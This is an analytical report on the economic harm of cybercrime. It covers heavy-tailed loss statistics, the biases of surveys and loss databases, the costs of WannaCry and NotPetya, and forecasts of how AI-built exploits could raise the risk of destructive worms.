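Dacorogna and colleagues report that insurers usually put the index between 1.2 and 2 for windstorms, floods and pandemics, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for earthquakes. The central estimates for malicious losses to firms are close to the values for earthquakes. When the index is 1 or less, reinsurers offer only limited cover, which gives their own losses a finite mean.

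### How the analyst's choices change the answer

Even with the same data, the index depends on choices that have no obviously right answer. Statisticians call the resulting danger model risk.

The choice of estimator can affect whether the mean loss appears finite. Eling and colleagues also tried a lower threshold for malicious losses in the SAS data, which put 136 losses in the tail. Hill's estimator then gave a tail index of 0.70, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.82, so the mean looked infinite. Rank-size regression on the same losses gave 0.84, with an interval of 0.66 to 1.04, so the mean could be finite or infinite.

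The threshold can matter even more. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't follow a power law, while a high one leaves too few losses to measure the tail. For the number of accounts affected by negligent incidents in Advisen, one standard rule put 2,055 incidents in the tail and gave an index of 0.38, while another put 27 in the tail and gave 0.74. Two other rules gave 0.62 and 0.88, and the researchers chose 0.74.

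SAS leaves out losses below $100,000, which helps to explain why its median malicious loss is $1.23 million and Advisen's is $150,000. The two databases still have similar Pareto indices, 0.97 for SAS and 0.90 for Advisen, because removing all losses below a cutoff from a Pareto distribution doesn't change its index. But the cutoff would greatly inflate the mean damage per successful attack, because the average would leave out the small losses.

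Errors in the largest amounts are more serious. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest French losses by hand. They found few errors, but 90% of those were missing decimal points, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. If five losses are 1.5, 2, 3, 6 and 200 times the threshold, Hill's estimator gives an index of 0.54. If the 200 should have been 2, the index is 1.07. An index of 1 or less implies an infinite mean, so a single missing decimal point can make a finite mean look infinite.

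The largest public figures for corporate losses may also be exaggerated. For 20 very large events, the Cyentia Institute found both a company filing and an outside estimate, usually from the media, and the filing usually gave the smaller loss. Analysts can trim the largest reported losses, but trimming nearly always makes the tail look thinner, and if the losses were real, it removes the events that matter most.

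### Losses that never reach a database

Only 3.5% of the events that Shevchenko and colleagues studied have a recorded loss, and 83% of the events took place in the United States. Firms often avoid reporting incidents because they fear losing their customers' trust. Individuals may report an even smaller share. Dacorogna and colleagues cite an estimate that France had about 250 times as many ransomware cases as complaints.

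Multiplying an average loss by a number of incidents is risky when loss amounts are missing. The recorded losses in Advisen total about $50 billion. Multiplying their $11 million average by all 132,126 events would give $1.4 trillion. The true figure is probably between the two, but that range is far too wide to be of much use.

Under-reporting can also bias the estimated tail index if larger losses are more likely to become public. Suppose that a loss ten times larger is 60% more likely to enter the database. A true index of 1.1 would then appear to be 0.9, because smaller losses are missing more often. A fairly modest bias could make a finite mean look infinite. Secrecy about the very largest losses would have the opposite effect.

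Eling and colleagues tested for such a bias using US state laws that require firms to disclose data breaches. If firms had been hiding certain kinds of incident, the mix of recorded losses and victims should have changed when each law took effect. They compared the six months before and after in 17 states and found no consistent change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covers only breaches of personal data, and each state had so few recorded losses that the test could easily have missed a bias of the size just described.

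Delays in recording incidents also make the effects of AI harder to see. In Advisen, the median time from an incident to its first notice was 33 days, and the median time from that notice to the incident's entry in the database was another 538 days. Advisen added many old cases in bulk between 2016 and 2018, so the delay for new cases may be shorter. Still, such a database will undercount incidents in the latest years, and a recent rise in attacks could at first look like a fall.

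### One organisation's complete log

An organisation's internal records avoid much of this problem, because staff log incidents that would never make the news. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (Kuypers and Maillart, 2018) analysed 60,767 incidents at one large American organisation between November 2008 and January 2015. It measured severity by the hours staff spent on each incident. The 100 largest incidents, fewer than one in 600, accounted for 25% of the total hours.

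The tail index was about 1.5, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. In some periods, a few incidents were far larger than even that distribution would predict. In one period of about six months, 14 of 3,355 incidents took 45% of the hours, and a single incident took 23%. The tail became thinner over the years as the organisation got better at dealing with large incidents.

Hours of effort are a poor measure of damage to society, though. A $50 million theft might take a few days to investigate, while a false alarm could occupy a team for a week. The hours also leave out lost sales and any harm to customers or other firms. The number of staff limits how many hours an organisation can spend, but it doesn't limit the damage from a worm. The index for damage could therefore be much lower than the 1.5 for effort.

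A few incidents can account for much of the harm even without a skilled attacker. At one organisation, a few very large cases took 45% of all the time that staff spent on lost or stolen devices, though these cases may have involved no attacker at all. They disappeared after the organisation encrypted its devices. Some of the effort saved was legal and administrative work, because most American states don't require a firm to notify anyone when the lost data were fully encrypted.

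### Who caused the losses

Most loss databases don't record how skilled the attacker was, and many of their entries have no attacker. In the study by Eling and colleagues, 47% of the 5,789 Advisen incidents with a known loss were privacy violations by the firms themselves, such as contacting consumers without permission, and only 43% were malicious. A tail index for all "cyber losses" is therefore weak evidence about attackers.

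Malicious incidents don't consistently cost more than negligent ones. In Advisen, the average malicious loss was $17.8 million and the average negligent loss was $15.2 million, but losses vary so much that this gap could easily be due to chance. In the SAS data, malicious incidents averaged $27 million and negligent ones $57 million. Negligent losses also have a heavier tail than malicious ones in Advisen but a lighter tail in SAS.

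Both databases show that accidents can have a very heavy tail. The size of an accident or an attack depends on how much data or business it affects, so a heavy tail is not evidence that elite attackers are behind the largest losses.

Maillart and Sornette attribute the heavy tail of breach sizes to differences in the size of the victims. They found that the largest possible breach grows with the size of the organisation raised to the power 1.3, so a breach ten times larger requires an organisation about six times larger. By Zipf's law, a common pattern in the sizes of firms, organisations six times larger are about six times rarer. Breaches ten times larger should therefore also be about six times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index of 1/1.3, or 0.77. This is within the margin of error of the 0.7 they measured. If they are right, equally skilled attackers who hit firms at random would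 produce the same tail. But their argument is about breached records, and it may not hold for destructive attacks that spread from one firm to another.

The Cyentia Institute sorted large cyber losses by type of actor. It collected 103 events from 2015 to 2019 that had cost at least $20 million or exposed at least 20 million records, and found a usable loss estimate for 74. Organised criminal groups caused 52 of the events, with a median loss of $30 million. State-affiliated groups caused 20, with a median of $114 million and a total of $7.8 billion, or 43% of the known losses.

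That is the most direct evidence here that a small set of well-resourced attackers causes a large share of the biggest losses, but the 43% depends heavily on two cases. The state-affiliated share would be about 30% without NotPetya, which accounts for $3.5 billion, and about 60% without Facebook's $5.1 billion loss from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a developer shared users' data with third parties. The analysts also counted each firm hit by NotPetya as a separate event. At least nine of the 20 state-affiliated events were part of that attack, so the 20 events represent at most 12 separate attacks.

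The sample also leaves out every loss below $20 million unless many records were exposed, so it can't show what share of all cyber harm states cause. And an attacker affiliated with a state isn't necessarily skilled. Logging in with a stolen password doesn't take a state's resources, and stolen or cracked passwords and similar methods played a part in 46 of the 103 events. Those 46 events cost $10 billion in total.

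## Harm from many low-skill attacks

Databases of corporate losses leave out most mass attacks, because a stolen card number rarely makes the news. To include them, Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the annual global cost of all cybercrime. They reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars, and built their own from the sources they trusted most.

The estimated total cost is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly. Businesses and public bodies lose or spend another $200 billion because of attacks, and organisations spend about $100 billion on prevention.

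The highest of the older estimates, $22.5 trillion, would be about 22% of the world's economic output. It comes from a 2018 RAND model that took the share of revenue firms lost in about 900 recorded incidents and applied it to whole industries. Because the model treats every firm as if it had been hit, its estimate is better read as a measure of potential losses than of actual ones.

### From two surveys to a world total

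The business figure starts with a British government survey of 2,180 firms, published in 2025. Of these firms, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group had suffered a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or corrupted software. The worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average. Multiplying the three numbers gives about $730 per firm, counting the firms that lost nothing. The rest is scaling:

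$730 × 3 × 1.43 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

The factor of 3 converts the cost of a firm's worst incident into the cost of all its incidents that year. Britain has 1.43 million firms with employees. The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, and the factor of 32 scales the British total up to the world by GDP. Lukosiute and colleagues round the result to $200 billion, of which about $125 billion is the cost of cleaning up after attacks.

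The factor of 3 is a guess. If the worst incident were an affected firm's only cost, the total would be $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected firm notices each year cost as much as the worst, the total would be $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the total is nearer the low end, because one bad incident probably accounts for much of a firm's yearly loss.

For individuals, they use a 2020 survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles, who asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of crime, including card fraud, goods that never arrived and extortion. The average loss was $49 per adult per year, and bank and card fraud accounted for $38 of it. The scaling is similar:

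$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

Here 1.25 adjusts for inflation, 0.30 is the six crimes' share of all cybercrimes against individuals, 267 million is the number of American adults, and 3.8 is the ratio of world GDP to American GDP.

The 0.30 looks out of date. Lukosiute and colleagues say the six crimes' share had fallen to 14% by 2024, and they list 14% among their inputs, but their calculation uses 30%. With 14%, individuals would lose about $440 billion a year and the overall total would be about $740 billion. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report by the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, cites an industry estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. That is close to the $440 billion for individuals, but the match may well be a coincidence.

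The evidence on cyber defence spending is the weakest. Three market research firms put global spending on cybersecurity in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues took about $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed half goes on prevention, since the rest may overlap with clean-up costs they had already counted.

Scaling by GDP assumes that cybercrime takes the same share of every economy, which is doubtful because police, banks and criminals' preferences differ between countries. The total also leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, lost trust in online services and harm to national security. It includes spying in principle, but surveyed firms can't report spying they haven't noticed.

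### Hacking and fraud

Lukosiute and colleagues separate cyber-dependent crimes, which target computers or data, from cyber-assisted crimes, which are older crimes such as fraud committed using technology. Locking a hospital's files is cyber-dependent, while persuading a widower to invest in a fake currency exchange is cyber-assisted and doesn't require breaking into anything.

Data breaches and fraud are both counted, partly because they are linked. Attackers carry out most data breaches to steal personal information for resale, and a large part of fraud uses information from breaches.

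Complaints from the public to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) show how much of the reported loss is fraud. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. The table shows some of the main types of complaint. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

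| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 41% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 15% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | 10% |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 | 6% |
| Data breach at an organisation | 3,963 | $435 million | $109,800 | 2% |
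| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 | 1% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 | 0.2% |

By the FBI's count, fraud caused 85% of the losses. Ransomware, breaches at organisations, other malicious software, hijacked phone numbers and networks of hijacked computers together caused only 2.5%. The share that involved hacking could be larger. It rises to 9% if personal data breaches are included, and to 23% if business email compromise, which sometimes starts with a break-in to an email account, is included too.

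Phishing's 1% is also misleading, because a phishing message is often the first step in a crime that appears under another heading.

Ransomware losses look small mainly because the FBI's figure normally excludes lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and outside help, and because some victims report no amount. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's article for the think tank CSIS, lists a $19 million ransom that one law firm paid in 2026, which is more than half of the ransomware loss that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. GovAI's total includes clean-up costs, so attacks on computer systems probably make up a much larger share of it than of the FBI's total.

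### Reported and actual losses

Most victims never report the crime to the authorities. According to a former head of IC3, its complaints covered only 10% to 12% of American victims in 2016, and Britain's National Crime Agency puts the reporting rate at around 14%. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted the 2024 losses for reporting rates from 10% to 90% and scaled the results to the world by GDP. Applied to the 2025 losses, the same method gives global losses of about $88 billion to $790 billion.

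The Consumer Federation of America has a higher estimate for the US alone. It puts the true loss in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported amount, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Assuming that 14% of losses are reported would give nearly the same total.

Multiplying reported losses in this way assumes that unreported losses are as large on average. They are probably smaller, since someone who lost a house deposit has more reason to report it than someone who lost $50. Some victims also get their money back. The FBI's recovery team freezes or recovers roughly 70% of the money in certain domestic cases of business email compromise, though it handles only a small part of the total.

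### How much low-skill attackers cause

Lukosiute and colleagues don't divide their $500 billion total by attackers' skill, but their figures allow rough bounds on the low-skill share. Firms buy defences against all attackers, so the $100 billion of defence spending can't sensibly be assigned to one group. If low-skill attackers caused all the rest, their share would be about $400 billion. If they caused all of the losses to individuals and none of the losses to businesses, it would be $200 billion.

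Even the $200 billion depends on what "low-skill" means. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost American complainants $7.2 billion in 2025, about a third of all reported losses. The FBI attributes it largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. The workers need little technical skill, but their employers have far more people and money than a lone hacker. Removing a third of individuals' losses to exclude this fraud would leave about $130 billion, though this adjustment is crude because it applies an American share to the whole world.

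Many thefts involve both skilled and unskilled criminals. UNICRI describes how "crime-as-a-service", the sale of criminal tools and services, has opened cybercrime to organised criminals with little technical expertise. If a skilled hacker steals a million card numbers and sells them to a thousand petty fraudsters, analysts could reasonably attribute the loss to the hacker or to the fraudsters.

A figure between $130 billion and $400 billion a year therefore seems reasonable for low-skill attacks, before allowing for errors in the total itself.

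### A few extreme answers can dominate a survey

Those errors could be large. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011), two Microsoft researchers, argue that surveys of cybercrime losses are so unreliable that nobody should put any faith in them. (Herley later co-wrote the survey that GovAI uses for individuals.)

"Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys" mainly argues that scaling a survey up to a whole population magnifies exaggerated losses. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each dollar that a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the estimate, and one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion. Underreporting doesn't cancel out these exaggerations, because a reported loss can't go below zero but has no upper limit.

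In a 2006 survey of identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, discarded the answers of two of its nearly 5,000 respondents. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses of $15.6 billion. In some surveys, answers from one or two people appear to account for 90% of the estimate, according to a later article by Florêncio and Herley quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012).

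Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 has about 20 victims, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, one of them will account for about half of the total. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% habitually make things up, half of the people who report being victims could be lying. Victims may also be more likely than others to respond, and if they are five times as likely, the survey will overstate how common a rare crime is about fivefold.

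GovAI's surveys are larger than many that Florêncio and Herley criticised, but they have the same weakness: one false answer can greatly inflate the estimate. If the 10,000 American respondents are weighted equally, each dollar of loss that one of them reports adds about $420,000 to the world total. A single false claim of $50,000 would add $21 billion, a tenth of individuals' estimated losses.

The business survey's estimate may be even more sensitive to a single large loss. The survey's percentages imply that only about 150 firms had a harmful outcome, so one more loss of £1 million would raise the estimate for businesses by about 80%. A loss of that size wouldn't be extraordinary, since the average loss in Advisen's database is about $11 million.

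A small sample can also make the average loss too low, because it will usually miss the rare firm with an enormous loss. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge this. The British survey has cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, although some firms employ over 100,000. Florêncio and Herley point to a remedy in the American survey of household wealth, which deliberately oversamples rich households. A cybercrime survey could do the same with very large firms.

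Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys because the alternatives have biases that are harder to correct. Complaints come from an unknown fraction of victims, and databases built from news reports overrepresent spectacular incidents. A random sample includes people who never told the police. The researchers also chose surveys with published methods. For surveys of individuals, they chose ones with questions in plain language, so that respondents would not confuse one crime with another.

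These are good reasons to prefer large surveys, but they address under-reporting better than they address extreme answers. A survey of this kind can probably distinguish $50 billion from $500 billion, but it can't distinguish $400 billion from $600 billion, and Lukosiute and colleagues don't claim that it can.

### Why twice the attempts may not mean twice the harm

In the four-factor sum, doubling the number of attempts doubles expected harm if the other factors stay the same. Whether they do depends on the kind of attack.

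*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while the cost of a targeted attack rises with each extra victim. Suppose $1,000 pays for either a million phishing messages or ten carefully researched approaches. If the messages fool one person in 100,000 and take $500 from each, they bring in $5,000, or half a cent per recipient. To earn as much, the targeted attacker must average $500 per person approached, which is 100,000 times as much, so it makes sense to approach only people who visibly have a lot to steal.

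If sending another million messages costs almost nothing, criminals have probably already sent nearly all the messages worth sending, so making mass attacks even cheaper would add little harm. Cutting the labour in targeted crimes would add more, because many people who are now too poor to be worth an attacker's time would become profitable victims. Investment fraud and business email compromise, which usually take more work per victim than phishing, made up 10% of the FBI's complaints in 2025 and 56% of the losses.

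The number of people who will fall for a scam is finite, which limits how many more victims criminals can gain by sending more messages. Suppose each person can be caught only once a year and messages reach people at random. If criminals now catch 5% of those who could be fooled, doubling the messages catches 9.75%, almost twice as many. If they already catch 50%, doubling catches 75%, only half as many again. In the American survey, the victimisation rates for the six crimes add up to about 5% of adults. Doubling the messages would therefore nearly double the number of victims if all adults are equally gullible, but would increase it by only about half if just one adult in ten could ever be fooled.

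Victims' savings also run out, so a retired couple who lose theirs one year can't lose them again the next. In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over lost about $38,000 per complaint, while people in their twenties lost about $5,000. The two groups differ in many ways, but older people usually have more to steal.

A thief who steals a bank password still has to move the money out of the victim's account before the bank reverses the transfer, and often needs somebody else's account to receive it. If a group can empty only 100 accounts a month, stealing 200 passwords instead of 100 brings in nothing extra. Cryptocurrency has probably loosened this limit, because victims can send it directly to a criminal and no bank can reverse the payment. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total reported.

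The number of new attackers could greatly overstate the additional harm if they compete for the same victims. In *A Profitless Endeavor* (2008), Herley and Florêncio compare phishing to a common pasture that too many farmers use. Each new phisher takes some victims whom another would otherwise have robbed, so average earnings fall until phishing pays no better than the criminals' other options.

Labour limits frauds that take weeks of conversation. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that 370,000 to 500,000 people are forced to work in scam centres, and guess that scam workers bring in $35 billion to $111 billion a year, or roughly $95,000 to $300,000 per worker at the lower head count. A scam centre that sends twice as many opening messages still needs enough workers to answer the replies. AI that could hold the conversations would remove much of this limit.

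If an email filter blocks 99% of a million messages, 10,000 get through. If the criminals send two million and the filter blocks 99.5% because the larger campaign is easier to recognise, 10,000 still get through. But if they find a way to get 2% of the original million past the filter, 20,000 get through without their sending any more.

Banks, police and victims adapt as well. The FBI says its operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in potential losses since 2024. But adaptation costs money, and GovAI's total includes defence spending as a cost of crime. If attacks doubled and firms responded by spending 50% more on prevention, the total would rise by $50 billion even if thefts stayed the same.

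Defences are also unequal. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses, because AI companies have given their strongest security tools mainly to large organisations. For the first two months after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, only about 50 organisations had access. Defences could therefore improve on average while many organisations remain easy to attack.

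Given these limits, doubling the attempts would probably less than double the harm, but it could also more than double it. If a bank's fraud team can check 1,000 suspicious payments a day and criminals make 2,000, some payments that the team would have stopped will go through, so a larger share of attempts will succeed.

The FBI's records suggest that harm can grow much faster than the number of crimes. Between 2020 and 2025, complaints rose by 27%, from 791,790 to 1,008,597, while reported losses rose about fivefold, from $4.2 billion to $20.9 billion. Most of that growth came from larger losses per complaint, which almost quadrupled on average before adjusting for inflation. This is only a rough check, because complaints don't measure attempts and people's willingness to report may have changed.

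## Harm from rare, severe attacks

Surveys of ordinary firms reveal little about attacks that happen once a decade, so Halstead and Righetti used case histories and expert judgement to estimate the harm from worms that destroy or lock data. They leave out espionage and physical sabotage, so their totals cover only part of the harm that severe attacks could do.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two worms of this kind spread around the world in 2017, and they may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Both depended on the leak of EternalBlue, an elite Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built by 2012 and used for spying for at least five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed it.

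On 12 May, North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom. It reached about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours before a security researcher activated a kill switch that its makers had left in the code. North Korea earned only about $250,000 from the attack.

Russia released NotPetya on 27 June. It entered organisations through a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread inside their networks. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their data. About three-quarters of the roughly 670,000 infected computers were in Ukraine. The rest included machines at the shipping company Maersk, which had an office in Ukraine, and at many Russian firms.

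### How much damage they did

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method, by Crosignani and colleagues (2023). Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight infected firms outside Ukraine. They then compared firms further down those firms' supply chains with similar firms that had no such link, and found a $7.3 billion drop in revenue. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 prices. About 80% of it fell on firms that the worm never infected, so a database of victims' own losses would miss that share.

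The study could overstate the damage, because customers Maersk turned away may have gone to rivals, or understate it, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian firms. A rough correction for the missing countries raises the total to $17 billion. Halstead and Righetti also tried a cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, and got $2.6 billion worldwide. They settled on around $10 billion.

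There is less evidence on the cost of WannaCry. If each infection had cost as much as one of NotPetya's, which Halstead and Righetti put at about $17,000, the total would be $4 billion. That is probably too high, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. A study of English hospitals found costs of £6 million. Scaling this up to the whole health service and then to the world gives about $1 billion, though Halstead and Righetti call the assumptions behind this calculation highly subjective. WannaCry may therefore have fallen just short of the $1 billion that defines a severe attack.

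### Worst-case versions

Both attacks could easily have been worse. WannaCry's makers did not need to include a kill switch, Russia chose to aim NotPetya at one country, and a patch was available before either attack. Halstead and Righetti used several methods to estimate the damage from a version without these limits, and compared the results with a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's.

| Method | Implied damage | Main weakness |
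|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Assumes that defenders do nothing and that every infection costs the same |
| Apply NotPetya's claimed cost to Ukraine (0.5% of GDP) to the whole world | $408 billion | Depends on a claim that nobody can verify |
| Replace 5% of the world's 2 billion computers at $500 each | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
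| Lloyd's scenarios | $85 billion to $193 billion | Some of the calculations are opaque |

The third row contains a mistake, because 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The extrapolation in the first row is unreliable because its result depends so heavily on how long the worm spreads. Six extra hours would cost $66 billion, and twelve would cost $2.2 trillion. In practice, firms would disconnect their machines, and the worm would slow down as it ran out of new ones to infect. Damage would also grow more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have had to stop work, so losing the rest would do less additional damage.

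Lloyd's published its scenarios in 2019 under the name Bashe. In the mildest, a criminal syndicate emails a worm that spreads through 250,000 companies and locks about 30 million computers. Losses total $85 billion, of which $50 billion is lost productivity and consumption, $26 billion is indirect losses to other businesses, $8 billion is clean-up and $1 billion is ransom. In the worst, the worm reaches 613,000 companies and also deletes backups, which brings the total to $193 billion.

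Lloyd's figures imply a cost of about $2,800 per computer, a sixth of the estimate for NotPetya, so the extrapolations from the 2017 attacks may be too high. But Lloyd's assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of a company's machines, while NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. The Bashe worm also needs an employee to open a file, while an elite exploit doesn't. Weighing all this, Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case attack in 2017 would have cost around $100 billion.

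Lloyd's calls its scenarios unlikely but plausible, which isn't precise enough to calculate expected harm. If the $85 billion attack had a 1% chance each year, it would add $850 million to expected annual harm.

### What the record implies

Two severe worms struck between 2009 and 2025, which implies about a 13% chance of one in any given year. Together they cost about $11 billion, or roughly $700 million a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion.

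With only two events, the 95% interval for the yearly chance runs from about 1.5% to 36%. That range is probably too narrow, because it treats the attacks as independent. They came less than seven weeks apart and used the same leaked tool, so an analyst could reasonably count them as one event.

The average damage is just as uncertain. NotPetya accounts for about nine-tenths of the $11 billion, and a single $100 billion attack in the same period would have raised the yearly average to about $7 billion. Sixteen years without such an attack is weak evidence that one can't happen. Even if the chance were 17% a year, there would be a 5% probability of seeing none in 16 years.

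### Who could launch a worm, and who would

Halstead and Righetti also estimated how able and how willing each tier of attacker is. They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people who had scored highly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments) the same questions. In the table, "willing" is the chance that at least one actor in the tier would launch a data-destroying worm within a year if it could. The other columns give the chance that an actor in the tier could do the work with 12 months of effort. Each cell lists the median estimates from Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

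| Highest level the actor can reach | Willing | Able to build an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, hobbyists | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| OC2, individual professionals | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| OC3, criminal groups | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| OC4, states such as North Korea | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
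| OC5, the most capable states | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

All three groups think that the weakest actors are the most willing and the least able. There is good evidence that elite exploits are out of their reach. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, and brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If even a small fraction of the 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals could produce such exploits, prices would be far lower.

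The evidence on willingness is more mixed. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight major worms between 1999 and 2004 to individuals, often tentatively, and only two of those worms damaged data. The others mostly clogged networks or took over computers for later use. Still, an estimate near 100% is reasonable for a tier with a million members, because only one of them has to want to destroy things.

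The other steps are hard too. Anyone could get EternalBlue after April 2017, yet no individual or criminal gang is known to have used it for a worm as destructive as WannaCry. An unknown developer released EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked NSA tools, but it had no destructive payload and the developer withdrew it after press attention. Perhaps attackers lacked the skill to finish a worm before most computers had the patch. Even WannaCry, which a state made, was full of errors.

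### Why states hold back

The most capable states could probably launch a worst-case worm today, so the risk depends heavily on their restraint. One reason for restraint is that worms are hard to aim. Russia's NotPetya worm damaged Russian companies too, and Russia isn't known to have used another since, even during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An elite exploit is also more useful for spying, which other governments tolerate in practice, and using it in a worm would soon expose it.

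North Korea has less to fear from retaliation, because it is already under heavy sanctions and has few computers on the internet. But it makes far more money from targeted theft than from indiscriminate attacks. It stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in 2025, about 6,000 times what the WannaCry worm earned.

These motives could change in a war. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts of a 0.4% to 4% yearly chance of war between top-tier states, and guess that such a war would have a 20% to 50% chance of leading to a destructive worm. Together, these figures imply a 0.1% to 2% yearly chance of a war that leads to such a worm. Restraint also did not stop other states from using the NSA's tool, so a careful government can still add to the risk by losing control of what it builds.

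Criminal groups are the most disputed case, with estimates of their willingness to attempt broad destruction ranging from 4% to 90%. The low figure reflects the lack of any known attempt by such a group, although some probably had the ability between 1998 and 2008. One Ukrainian gang built the Conficker worm in 2008, which infected about 10 million computers, and then hardly used it because it had attracted so much attention. The case for a higher figure is that this tier also includes terrorist organisations, which may not care about arrest.

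Multiplying across each row of the table and combining the tiers gives a yearly chance of attack of about 4% using the authors' medians, 38% using the experts' and 26% using the superforecasters'. Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over the full range of answers, so their results differ somewhat. The experts' figure is slightly above the range the historical record supports, and the authors' is a third of the historical rate. Most of the gap between the groups comes from their different estimates of how willing states and gangs are to attack, which no test of an AI system can measure.

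### If AI could build elite exploits

For the survey's AI scenario, respondents then imagined that a study at the end of 2025 had found that 25% of individual professional hackers could use AI to build an elite exploit within three months. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. The results are conditional on these assumptions, so they aren't forecasts of what AI will do.

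The survey ran in two waves. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts estimated the risk directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts gave the estimates of ability and willingness in the table above, so each expert median there is based on four answers. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the threat that left out the authors' own numbers. They had no chance to discuss their answers, and nobody can check forecasts about an imaginary finding against real outcomes.

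| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts: no further AI progress | Experts: AI scenario | Superforecasters: no further AI progress | Superforecasters: AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The median expert estimates that the chance of a $10 billion attack rises about 3.5-fold, or 29 percentage points. The median superforecaster estimates a 3-fold rise, or 10 points. Each such attack costs at least $10 billion by definition, so these increases add at least $2.9 billion and $1 billion a year in expected harm, respectively.

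The risk model produces a similar result. Halstead and Righetti find that expected harm from the first severe worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, using estimates of ability revised for the AI scenario and damage of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because many of the same people supplied both sets of answers.

The $1 billion to $10 billion range may also be too low, because it describes the medians of the simulated results, whereas expected harm is a mean. Suppose damage follows a lognormal distribution, with a 5% chance of being below $1 billion and a 5% chance of being above $150 billion. The median attack would then cost $12 billion and the mean attack $39 billion, so using the median would understate expected harm about threefold. Halstead and Righetti give $10 billion as the lower bound elsewhere in their study. Using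 that bound would triple the median but raise the mean by only about 40%, because the mean depends mostly on the largest attacks.

### Why the direct estimates of total damage look too high

Halstead and Righetti consider the baselines of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible because they are about ten times an estimate based on the record. Smaller worms can't plausibly explain the difference, because worms spread exponentially and the largest attacks should therefore cause most of the damage.

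The short record makes this argument weaker than it looks. A 15% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack would produce $15 billion in expected harm per year, and sixteen years without such an attack wouldn't rule out a probability that high.

A better reason for doubt is that the respondents' answers are inconsistent. If the median expert's 12% chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion accounts for most of the $15 billion, such attacks must cost about $125 billion on average. For the superforecasters, the average must be about $200 billion. The first average is close to the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti treat as a rough upper bound, and the second is above it.

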